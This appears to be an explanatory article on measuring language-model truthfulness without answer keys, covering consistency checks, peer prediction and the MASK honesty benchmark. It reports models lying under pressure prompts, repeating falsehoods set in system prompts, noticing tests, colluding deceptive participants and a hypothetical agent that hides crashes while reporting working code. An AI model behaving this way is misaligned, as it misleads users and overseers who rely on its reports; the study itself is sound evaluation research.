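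The result also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. *HACK* (2025) found that lowering it from 1 to 0.5 increased the number of hallucinations that Mistral models gave with apparent certainty. An examiner can therefore make a model look more certain without changing what it has learned. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained to decline unanswerable questions produces "I don't know" with low entropy, just as it does when it states a fact it knows well. An examiner has to exclude abstentions before treating low entropy as a sign of knowledge.

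### How often is a model consistently wrong?

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured this on a large scale. Fifty-three members of a graduate computer science course asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models difficult questions, 50 times each. On a set of four-option science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, so accepting it whenever agreement was that high would have meant accepting almost as many wrong answers as right ones.

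GPT-4.1 mini, the smaller version, agreed with itself less often but was right slightly more often, 52% of the time against 48%. Agreement correlated positively with correctness for every model and question set Ding tested, but far too weakly to use as a confidence score. Some of the agreement on the science questions came from a preference for particular option positions, which would not affect free-text answers. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, the error rate among its high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%. Current models are much more capable, so these error rates are out of date, but a more capable model can still repeat its mistakes.

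Two recent methods measure variation more finely, but a model with a stable false belief would still do well on both. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a successor to SelfCheckGPT, includes a module that flags a word as suspicious if neither it nor its near-synonyms appear often in the other answers. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, which builds on semantic entropy, interprets incompatible answers as a sign that the model has no stable belief about the question.

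### Questioning a long answer claim by claim

Long answers can agree for a bad reason. If a model gets someone's profession wrong in the first sentence of a biography, it tends to invent a career to match, and several of its biographies may share the same mistake. When asked about the profession on its own, the model may give a different answer each time. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, use this difference to detect invented details. Their method, interrogative uncertainty quantification, has five steps:

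1. The model writes five long answers to the same prompt. The researchers exclude refusals.
2. The model splits each answer into atomic claims and writes up to three questions about each claim.
3. It answers each question several times in a separate session, without seeing the long answer.
4. It estimates how far these short answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. The claim's "faithfulness" is 1 minus the average contradiction.
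5. The method combines this with the share of the five long answers that support the claim. A contradiction also counts against later claims, but less so the further away they are.

For example, if four of five biographies call a man an architect, the support for that claim is 80%. If the model answers "architect", "engineer" and "painter" when asked separately for his profession, two of the three answers contradict the claim, so the claim's faithfulness might be only a third.

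The formula printed in the paper has a problem because it calculates uncertainty by multiplying a claim's support by its weighted *un*faithfulness. If two claims had the same weighting, the one with more support would count as more uncertain, so the published results presumably used a different version.

Those results show a modest gain. Across six models, the method's average AUROC on biographies was 0.864, compared with 0.833 when claims were scored by the share of long answers that support them. On LongFact's broader topics, the averages were 0.740 and 0.723. The method used about 47% more tokens than an earlier method that also checks claims across several answers.

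These figures rely on labels from GPT-4o, which compared each claim with a Wikipedia article, so gaps in Wikipedia may have made some true claims look false. The method itself needs no labels, but it assumes that short, separate answers show what the model knows. If the model has learned a myth, it will probably repeat it in the separate session, so no contradiction will appear.

### Answers that must fit together

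An examiner can also ask different questions whose answers have to be compatible. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this for models that may answer more accurately than their examiners could. The examiner needs a rule for how the relationship between the questions constrains their true answers. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives 40% for the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the examiner can't tell which.

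Fluri and colleagues first tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board should not change who is winning. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's evaluations of each position and its rotated or mirrored version, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A deliberate search for inconsistencies found up to nine times as many, so a low failure rate on random questions does not mean that failures are hard to find.

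The language models failed more obviously. GPT-4 forecast that sporting records would get worse over time, which is impossible. GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail after the researchers had added crimes to the suspect's criminal record. This inconsistency reveals an error even if nobody knows the right bail decision.

For forecasts, examiners can also measure the size of an inconsistency. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 55% chance of not happening. By its own estimates, $0.60 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and $0.55 is a fair price for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone who sold the model both tickets would collect $1.15 and pay out $1, for a guaranteed profit of 15 cents. Such a guaranteed profit is called arbitrage, and *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses it as one measure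 of inconsistency. Results on some of the checks, particularly those on conditional probabilities, correlated strongly with the forecasters' Brier scores, which measure accuracy once the outcomes are known.

That correlation makes consistency a useful early indicator, since the examiner can measure it years before the events happen. But the correlation was observed among the forecasters in the study and isn't logically guaranteed. A forecaster could believe one detailed, false story about the future, and assign 100% to everything in it and 0% to everything else. These probabilities would satisfy every rule, yet the forecaster would get the worst possible Brier score on each question where the story is wrong. Contradictory answers can't all be true, so a contradiction proves an error, but consistency shows only that the answers could all be true together.

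Even a contradiction proves an error only if the examiner's rule for what counts as a contradiction is right. "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" and "The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon" contradict each other only if both refer to the naked eye. If a model interprets one of them as allowing a telescope, it can accept both without making a mistake.

Rewording a question is a simple version of the same test, since the answer should stay the same. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that at least one rewording corrects, which it calls semantic illusions, from errors that survive every rewording. It calls the persistent errors "confabulation", although Farquhar and colleagues use that word for unstable ones. An examiner needs the correct answer to sort errors into these types. Without it, conflicting answers still reveal a mistake, but the examiner can't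 tell a persistent error from a consistently correct answer.

### Is an inconsistent model dishonest?

*BeHonest* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2024) treats consistency as one of three parts of honesty, along with self-knowledge and not deceiving people. In one of its four consistency tests, a model answers a multiple-choice question, and the user replies, "Are you sure?" and suggests a randomly chosen wrong answer. GPT-4o kept its original answer 94% of the time and Llama 3 70B only 34%. In another test, models judged whether their own earlier answers to open questions were reasonable. Here Llama 3 70B was the most consistent of the nine models, endorsing 94% of its answers. Evidently, giving in to a user is a different failing from not recognising one's own answer as reasonable.

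A model that keeps its answer when questioned counts as consistent even if the answer is wrong. Chern and colleagues found cases where a model corrected a mistake after the user questioned it, and the scoring counts this against the model. The other two tests compare a model's accuracy under different prompt formats, so they require an answer key.

Chern and colleagues also concede that their benchmark can't separate dishonesty from inability. A model might change its answer deliberately to suit the prompt, or because of how it generates text one token at a time. Inconsistency therefore proves that an answer is wrong, but not that the model lied. To test for a lie, researchers need evidence of what the model believes, and they also use consistency to look for that.

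### When several models agree

Asking several models seems a natural way to catch a mistake that one of them makes every time. This works well if the models make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues show how much depends on that. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the rates at which two models accept false claims, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

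*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept only 1% of them. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues found for models' written verdicts, both will accept 3.25%. If the models make exactly the same mistakes, both will accept 10%, and the second model will catch no false claims that the first missed.

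*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models chose the same wrong answer much more often than chance would predict. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so replacing weak models with strong ones reduces the number of mistakes but may make the remaining ones harder to detect by comparing answers.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates how shared errors can make a majority vote unreliable. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best single model was right on 90.5% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, even though at least one model gave the correct answer to 98.4% of them.

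Logical checks can reveal some of these shared errors. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of opposite claims and both accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, so the examiner knows they share an error without knowing which claim is false. In the other four, both reject the true claim, which looks the same as agreement on the truth. The examiner can therefore conclude only that the models share at least six errors.

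In tests of 15 open models, this minimum was often well below the real figure. Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say "yes" too often and looked at pairs where two models accepted the same claim. On three of the datasets, that claim was typically false in 8–37% of cases, while contradictions could prove an error in only 2–11%. The minimum also falls as models become more consistent, whether or not they become more accurate. Training models never to contradict themselves could bring it to zero without correcting any of the false claims they share.

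Choosing models from different developers helped only a little. When Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

### Peer prediction

Economists face a similar problem when they want honest opinions that nobody can check, such as restaurant reviews. If reviewers were paid for agreeing with each other and 90% of diners liked the food, someone who disliked it would earn more by claiming to have liked it. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a way round this called *peer prediction*, which pays reviewers according to how much their report improves a prediction of what someone else will report. An unusual complaint can then earn a reward if it makes a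 similar complaint from another diner seem more likely than before.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question, and a separate model called the expert makes the predictions:

1. The expert sees the question and some of one participant's earlier answers. The software records the probability that the expert assigns to that participant's answer to the new question. This participant is the target.
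2. The expert then also sees another participant's answer, along with that participant's earlier answers. This participant is the source. The software records the probability of the target's answer again.
3. The source's score is the change in the logarithm of that probability:

log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

4. The participants take turns in each role, and each one's final score is its average as a source.

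Suppose the expert first gives the target's answer a probability of 20%. If seeing the source's answer raises this to 60%, the source scores ln 3, or 1.10. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the source scores −0.69, and if it makes no difference, the source scores 0. The expert never has to decide which answer is right.

A small example shows why honesty can score higher. A yes-or-no question is equally likely to have either answer, and two models each work out the right one 80% of the time, independently. If both report honestly, their answers match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An expert who knows this will raise the probability of a matching answer from 50% to 68%, and the source scores 0.066 on average. If the source always reports the opposite of what it thinks, the answers match only 32% of the time, and it scores −0.205 on average.

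Qiu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If all the models start with the same expectations about one another's answers, and the others are honest, no model can score higher on average by lying. A second theorem allows those expectations to differ, provided there are enough participants and experts and they are representative of the same population.

The proof also shows that coordinated lying can earn as much as honesty, though no stable arrangement can earn more. If both models in the example reverse their answers, the answers still match 68% of the time and each model still earns 0.066. The theorem doesn't guarantee true answers either. It shows that a model does best by reporting its own answer, even if that answer is a myth it learned from the same websites as the other models. If every model gives the same answer and the expert fully expects it, every score is zero,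 whether the answer is true or false.

### Does peer prediction work in practice?

Qiu and colleagues used about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects and hid the correct answers from the method. In the main training experiment, they made Llama 3.1 8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert, SmolLM-135M, was about one-sixtieth the size of the Llama model. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge worked less well.

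The answers and scores came from four copies of Llama, only one of which had instructions to deceive. This honest majority is the most favourable situation for the method.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish an honest copy of a model from a deceptive one. The table gives the share of questions on which the honest copy scored higher, for a selection of experts and participants.

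| Expert | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 360M | 72% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 80% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 70% | 44% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 53% | 67% | 65% |

Small experts often did as well as large ones or better. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and relies more on the source, so a misleading source hurts its predictions more. In their main comparison, peer prediction still worked when participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, while ordinary judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5–20 times their size. In one exception, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen was a good expert, but the 3-billion-parameter version did worse than guessing on one of the models.

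The scores were much worse at identifying which individual answers were correct. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 with the best expert and −0.16 with the largest, so wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones with the largest expert. Qiu and colleagues reply that correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong label are always low, but scores with a bell-shaped distribution that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would have a correlation of about 0.8. The choice of statistic also can't explain a negative correlation.

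They prefer to compare average scores with average accuracy in each subject, which gives a correlation of 0.50. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction therefore did worst on the kind of question that a purely generative model has to answer from memory.

### What if most of the models are lying?

With Mistral 7B as the expert, honest participants scored higher when one of the four participants was deceptive, but deceptive participants scored higher when there were two or three of them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only a model that lies alone, and that preventing collusion remains an open problem.

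Further experiments tested whether the method simply rewards answers that resemble the majority's. One used equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, and another used participants from different model families. Small experts still tended to do better in both. When the four-participant test was repeated with SmolLM-360M as the expert, the results were mixed with three deceptive participants, but a participant still tended to earn more by being honest if the others' answers stayed the same. This comparison matters most in training because it determines what the reward encourages.

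These replies are strongest against the objection that models simply conform. They do less to address shared training data, because the deceptive participants were told to lie and the honest ones could contradict them. If every model had learned the same myth, none would contradict it. The researchers also tested the model that Wen and colleagues had trained to win human approval, presenting it as a case of naturally arising deception. But that model usually lacked enough of the text to answer correctly, so it is a poor stand-in for a model that knows the truth and hides it.

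Peer prediction also gives only relative scores. It can rank one model above another, but a top score doesn't show how often that model is right.

### How much ground truth would be enough?

All these methods need some correct answers to show that they work, even if they don't need any to produce a score.

| Method | Assumption | Detects | Misses | Labels needed to validate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
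| Repeating the question | Inventions vary and knowledge doesn't | Arbitrary guesses | Stable myths and repeated lies | Questions that get the same answer every time |
| Questioning each claim separately | Separate answers show what the model knows | Details invented to fit a story | False beliefs the model also states separately | Claims that survive the questioning |
| Logical checks | The examiner's rule is correct | Contradictions | Coherent falsehoods | None to prove an error, but consistent answers to estimate the rest |
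| Comparing models | Models make different mistakes | Errors that only some models make | Errors they all make | Claims that all the models accept |
| Peer prediction | Enough other models are honest and have learned something true | A model that lies alone | Coordinated lies and shared myths | Questions from each subject, including some that most models get wrong |

Labels are most useful for answers that pass the test. An examiner who checks only suspicious answers will learn how many false alarms the method raises, but not how many errors it misses. The examiner can estimate the missed errors with a small answer key. If they label 200 randomly chosen answers that a model repeated every time and find that 20 are false, then about 10% of such answers are wrong, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

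As when correcting for a judge's errors, the labelled questions have to resemble the ones being scored. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on labelled examples to find false claims that two models both accepted, using the models' internal activity. Its AUROC was 0.82 on data like its training data and 0.64 to 0.66 on unfamiliar datasets. For forecasts, an examiner can wait for the outcomes and check whether the method worked. If nobody will ever learn the answers, the examiner has to validate the method on other questions and assume that models make similar mistakes on both sets.

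## How can a test find out what a model believes?

To show that a model lied, an examiner needs evidence that it contradicted its own belief. The simplest way to get this evidence is to ask the model about a fact when it has no reason to lie, ask again when it has one, and compare the answers.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 1,500 examples built around this comparison. MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. Researchers from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI designed it to score honesty separately from accuracy.

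### How MASK detects a lie

Each example concerns a proposition, a simple statement with one part left open. One of them is whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has five steps:

1. The model receives a *pressure prompt*, which gives it a reason to misstate the fact. For this proposition, the prompt might ask for a press release on behalf of a politician who boasts of having nearly ended poverty.
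2. In separate conversations, the software asks the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, it also asks two indirect questions about related details.
3. A judge model reads each response and notes which version of the proposition it commits to, if any. "All scientific evidence indicates" counts as a commitment, and "some people say" does not.
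4. If the neutral answers conflict, or the model doesn't know, MASK records that it has no belief about the proposition. Otherwise, the consistent answer counts as its belief.
5. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief. If they differ, the model has lied, and if they match, it was honest. If the model avoided committing itself under pressure, the response counts as an evasion.

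None of these steps requires knowing the correct answer, which here is 11.4%. Suppose a model believes the rate was below 5%. If it writes under pressure that the rate was above 5%, MASK counts the statement as a lie, even though it is true. If it still says the rate was below 5%, MASK counts the statement as honest but inaccurate.

Only the accuracy score, which measures how often the model's beliefs are true, requires ground truth. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the answer key, and a person searched the web whenever the two models disagreed. An error they shared could therefore have entered the key, but it would not change the lie score.

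Prompt writers still have to know the truth, because a prompt that pressures a model to say something false tests honesty only if the model recognises the falsehood. A model that believes the Moon landings were faked can write an article saying so and count as honest, so ignorance can raise a model's honesty score.

MASK also assumes that a model with no reason to lie will say what it believes. If a developer trained a model to deny a fault in one of its products no matter who asked, the model would deny it in the neutral conversations too. Its answers with and without pressure to lie would match, so MASK would count the model as honest.

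The consistency check removes many guesses but not all. A model that answered "yes" or "no" at random would give the same answer three times in a row on a quarter of the questions. If it also had to guess the two indirect questions correctly, it would pass about one time in 16. A model that tends to say "yes" could pass more often.

### How the prompts create pressure

People wrote the pressure prompts because earlier attempts to generate them automatically gave poor, repetitive results. Some prompts put the model in a situation where a well-known fact is inconvenient, and others ask it to stand by a falsehood it has already told. The rest ask it to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation.

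In another group of examples, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) provides a private fact and a reason to hide it from the user. These examples have no neutral questions because the prompt already states the fact. Having the fact in the prompt makes a contradiction easier to establish, but the result shows how a model treats information from its prompt rather than information it learned in training.

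Ren and colleagues tried to make the situations realistic. They avoided placeholder names such as "ABC Company", obvious fiction, matters of opinion and explicit orders to lie. They also ruled out prompts that claim "new evidence", because these might change the model's belief instead of leading it to contradict that belief. MASK counts only false statements, so misleading omissions don't affect a model's score.

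The researchers then used o3-mini to screen the prompts. One criterion was that an AI had to respond deceptively, and the researchers discarded or improved examples that failed. MASK's lie rates therefore describe behaviour on prompts selected for producing lies. Like TruthfulQA's scores, they do not estimate how often a model goes wrong in ordinary use.

### The 2025 results

Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models. Among the ten in their main table, lie rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

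The MASK Benchmark also compared 27 models by the amount of computation used to train them. Training computation had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score, so models trained with more computation tended to know more and lie more. Part of the reason is that small models often gave inconsistent answers to neutral prompts, and MASK cannot score an answer as a lie without a recorded belief to compare it with. Leaving out those cases weakened the negative correlation but did not remove it. The remaining cases include some where a model sincerely believes the falsehood, which probably happens more often with weaker models, so ignorance may explain some of the remaining correlation.

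In a stricter version, the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if the model lied even once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lying rate rose from 26.6% to 42.1%. If the model had an independent 26.6% chance of lying in every run, it would have lied at least once on about 95% of the prompts, so it must lie regularly on some prompts and hardly ever on others. Honesty on this measure did not correlate with training computation, excluding cases where the model had no belief.

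To check the judge model, the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand for each step where MASK relies on it. The judge's final verdicts matched theirs 86.4% of the time. That is accurate enough to tell Grok 2 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not to rank models whose scores are a point or two apart.

### Why evasion matters

The honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples on which the model lied. Suppose a model lies on 30 of 100 examples, answers honestly on 40 and evades the other 30. Its honesty score is 70%, but it lied on 43% of the examples it didn't evade (30 of 70).

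The table applies the same calculation to some of the published results. The "neither" column combines evasions with cases where the model had no consistent belief.

| Model | Lied | Honest | Neither | Honesty score | Lies among committed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 30% | 40% | 30% | 70% | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 21.6% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 56% |
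| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 67% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 49% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B have almost the same honesty score, but Claude gave more than twice as many honest answers. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that held a true belief on only 23% of the examples, has the best honesty score in the full results. When it took a position that matched or contradicted one of its beliefs, it lied about half the time.

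The honesty score gives a model the same credit for declining to write a false press release, which is good behavior, as for dodging a direct question from a worried customer, which is not. A model that does not know the answer also gets the same credit.

Improvements in the score are also hard to interpret because it measures only the absence of lies. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the score of Llama 2 7B, an older model, by 12.2%. Adjusting the model's internal activity to resemble its activity under an honest prompt raised it by 6.6%. These figures do not show how much of the gain came from honest answers and how much from evasion.

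### Results from 2026

Anthropic now reports MASK results when it releases a model. Claude Mythos Preview had an honesty rate of 95.4%, compared with 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's report on Mythos Preview. All three scores are far above the 73.4% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored in 2025. The comparison with that earlier score is rough, because Anthropic uses the public part of the test, which has been online since 2025, while the original figures also cover 500 unpublished examples.

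The trend has since reversed for at least one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. Its honesty rate was about 85%, against 91% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Opus 5. With 904 prompts, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The rate is the share of prompts on which the model did not contradict its belief, so evasions count as honest here too.

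Anthropic traces the decline to cases where the system prompt steers the model towards a false claim, for example that aliens built the pyramids or that the Moon landing was faked. Mythos 5.1 recognises in its reasoning before answering that the claim is false, but goes along with it anyway, partly because it judges the request to be "low-harm".

A separate audit in the same document found, by contrast, that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than earlier models in simulated conversations and tasks, and less likely to claim that it had finished a task when it hadn't. Its main measure of deceiving users covers only deception that nobody asked for. A model can evidently become less likely to deceive people unprompted and more willing to write falsehoods on request, and a single honesty score would not show both changes.

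### Is the model lying or playing a part?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), three researchers at Google DeepMind, were looking for clear examples of *strategic deception*, in which an AI system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, they doubt that existing tests, including MASK, provide such examples. One of their three objections is that writing that aliens built the pyramids isn't a lie if everyone involved understands it as fiction.

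One MASK prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents under the White House and knows about a security incident. The President asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied by describing its rigid posture and steady voice, and assured the President that everything was secure. MASK would count this as a lie because it contradicts the prompt. Smith and colleagues think the model was treating the prompt as a writing exercise. If so, its answer was no more an attempt to deceive than an actor's false statement on stage.

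Researchers showed several Google models system prompts from MASK and asked whether the models would be likely to encounter such prompts in real use. As a control, they used prompts that developers had written for real applications. All the models except Gemma, a smaller one, rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than the control prompts.

The question itself may have made the models suspicious, so the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of whoever wrote each prompt. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for MASK prompts, but rarely did for the control prompts.

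This is good evidence that Gemini can recognise the prompts as artificial when asked about them. It is weaker evidence that Gemini recognises this while answering them, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, although the stage directions in its reply to the President suggest that it sometimes does. MASK excluded obvious fiction, but a more capable model may recognise that a prompt is artificial even if it seemed realistic to its writer or to a 2024 model.

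Newer models seem to be better at noticing tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's examination of its models' internal activity during behavioural audits. A judge found signs that the model regarded the situation as a test, and that this shaped something it did, in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The audits did not use MASK prompts, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how the awareness changed the models' behaviour. Test awareness could shift a MASK score in either direction, since a model might behave better because it expects a grade, or tell a falsehood more readily because it thinks there is nobody to deceive.

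Ren and colleagues checked MASK's verdicts against GPT-4o's self-reports. After the model responded to each pressure prompt, they asked a follow-up question meant to take it out of its role and remove the pressure to lie. They counted a reply beginning with "Answer: No" as an admission of lying. Excluding evasions, the self-reports agreed with MASK's verdicts 83.6% of the time.

The baseline for this figure is about 67%. That share of GPT-4o's committed answers were lies, so a model that confessed every time would have agreed with MASK that often. GPT-4o agreed more often, so its self-reports carry some information about which of its answers were false. The check supports the claim that GPT-4o knew its statements were false. It can't show that GPT-4o meant anyone to believe them, because an actor who stepped out of character would also admit that the lines were untrue.

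Role-play is also a weaker excuse for some prompts than for others. A press release or a fake statistic can mislead readers who never see the prompt, however the model interpreted the request. The person who made the request is not deceived, so the model is more like a ghostwriter than a liar. A high lie rate on these prompts is a reason to worry about misuse, but it is weak evidence of whether the model would lie to its own user.

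### Does the prompt change the belief?

MASK takes a model's belief from one conversation and assumes the model still holds it in another. Smith and colleagues argue that this assumption can be wrong. As an illustration, they used ordinary system prompts, of the kind that tell an assistant its name and who trained it, to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen.

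A test like MASK would count Gemini's claim as a lie, since Gemini normally gives its real name. But Gemini kept to its new identity even when the researchers told it to stop role-playing. Changing its answer usually took long questioning with convincing evidence, or contrived prompts like those people use to get around a model's safeguards. When the system prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini readily stopped pretending. The researchers conclude that the original prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, which would make its claim an honest mistake.

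They considered whether Gemini was only following instructions, and rejected that explanation because the "pretend" version had a different effect. This doesn't fully rule it out, because companies often give a model a new name for their own products, and Gemini may have learned to keep up such an identity more firmly than a character in a game. Persistence alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has changed its belief or is still following an instruction.

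The same follow-up gave a different result with MASK. When the researchers told Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself, it almost always dropped the character from the MASK prompt and identified itself correctly. This makes it less likely that MASK prompts change a model's beliefs and more likely that the model is playing a part. The evidence is only indirect, because a prompt could change a model's other beliefs without changing its belief about its identity.

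The objection is more serious for some facts than for others. A system prompt is reasonable evidence about the model's own name, the company it works for or events after its training, so a sensible reader might well revise a belief because of it. But it is very poor evidence that the Moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5.1 identifies such claims as false before repeating them, which suggests that its belief stays the same in at least some of these cases.

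### A plan or a habit?

The third objection is that a false statement may be a learned reflex. Smith and colleagues compare this with animals, such as an opossum that deceives predators by instinct when it plays dead. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or may have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on a belief about what the opponent will think.

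Examiners can change what a language model's listener knows to test whether the model is stating a falsehood in order to deceive. If the model repeats the falsehood to someone who has just shown that they know the truth, it probably isn't saying it to create a false belief.

In MASK, Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the speaker intends others to believe, but they build the intent into the scenarios instead of checking for it. A developer could train a model to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. If a pressure prompt mentioned that name, MASK would record lies, even though the model might have no aims about Alice or her beliefs.

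In an additional experiment, the researchers estimated how much each model valued honesty by having it choose between outcomes, including ten honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet, and ten dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models that valued honesty more tended to lie less on MASK. The correlation was about −0.5, and it was stronger when the researchers excluded cases where the model had no belief. A simple reflex, such as the one about Alice, would not obviously produce this pattern. But the same training could have shaped both the choices and the lies without one causing the other.

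The objection is serious for Smith and colleagues, who want to know whether a deception detector would catch a system that is scheming against its developers, because a detector that responds to reflexes might miss planned deception. It makes little difference to someone who relies on a model's answers.

MASK can also miss deception, because it checks only one proposition per example. Smith and colleagues describe a prompt in which a church has a rodent infestation and a visitor asks whether the staff know of any rodents. The model said they did, which matches the proposition, so MASK counted the answer as honest. But the model also invented reassuring details, including that the rodents stayed well away from the part of the building used for weddings. When the researchers had another model read whole transcripts and look for lies, its verdicts often differed from MASK's, and on inspection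 the researchers frequently preferred that model's verdicts.

They accept that this matters less for MASK's original purpose of comparing how readily different models lie. Errors in individual verdicts can leave a ranking intact if they affect all the models alike, but the effect will be uneven if stronger models are more likely to see through the prompts.

### Do models have beliefs at all?

Testing whether a model contradicts its beliefs assumes that it has beliefs. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that this is controversial, but argue that models use facts consistently enough for the term "belief" to be meaningful. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will state this when asked, and will also give directions to Paris when someone in the south of France asks the way to the capital.

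They also cite studies of what happens inside models, which found that a network trained on the board game Othello keeps an internal record of the board and that Llama 2 models represent places and dates in a structured way. In MASK's results, larger models give consistent answers to the neutral questions more often. If consistent use is enough for belief, MASK's lie rate measures roughly what it is meant to, as long as the examiner excludes questions on which the model's answers are inconsistent.

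The MASK check tests only a small part of consistent use, because it relies on five answers to closely related questions. A model could give the correct poverty rate every time but not use it when estimating how many people need help with food. It would then be unclear whether the model believes the figure.

Smith and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with that belief helps to predict its behaviour. Such predictions link what an agent believes, what it wants and what it does, so we can often infer one of these from the other two. For example, we can infer what a hungry dog believes about an unattended plate of food from what it does, because we are fairly sure what it wants.

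If a person claims to trust a bridge but refuses to walk across it, their behaviour reveals what they believe. This kind of evidence is harder to get from a chatbot, because it does little except talk and it is much less clear what it wants, if it wants anything. If it says one thing in a neutral conversation and the opposite under pressure, both are only statements, and nothing about them shows which one reflects its belief. MASK always treats the neutral answer as the belief.

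On this view, treating a model's neutral answers as its beliefs is justified if those answers predict what the model does elsewhere. Models that act as agents offer a better test of this than chatbots. If a programming agent reports that its code works but then adds a step to hide crashes, that is evidence that it believed the code didn't work. An honesty score based only on conversation is more tentative. In some cases, two descriptions of a model's beliefs may predict its behaviour equally well, with no fact about which is correct.

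Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set a more demanding standard in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They ask when something inside a model should count as representing a belief, and propose four conditions:

- *Accuracy*: on subjects where we would expect the model to be well informed, what it represents as true should mostly be true.
- *Coherence*: its beliefs should fit together, so that it does not, for example, treat a claim and its negation as both very likely.
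- *Uniformity*: it should represent truth in the same way across different subjects.
- *Use*: what it represents as true should help to determine what it says and does.

These conditions come in degrees, and satisfying one is not enough. A pattern of internal activity might match the truth on geography questions but have no influence on the model's answers. MASK tests for coherence in a limited way and records accuracy, but it is based only on text, so it can't establish uniformity or use in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense.

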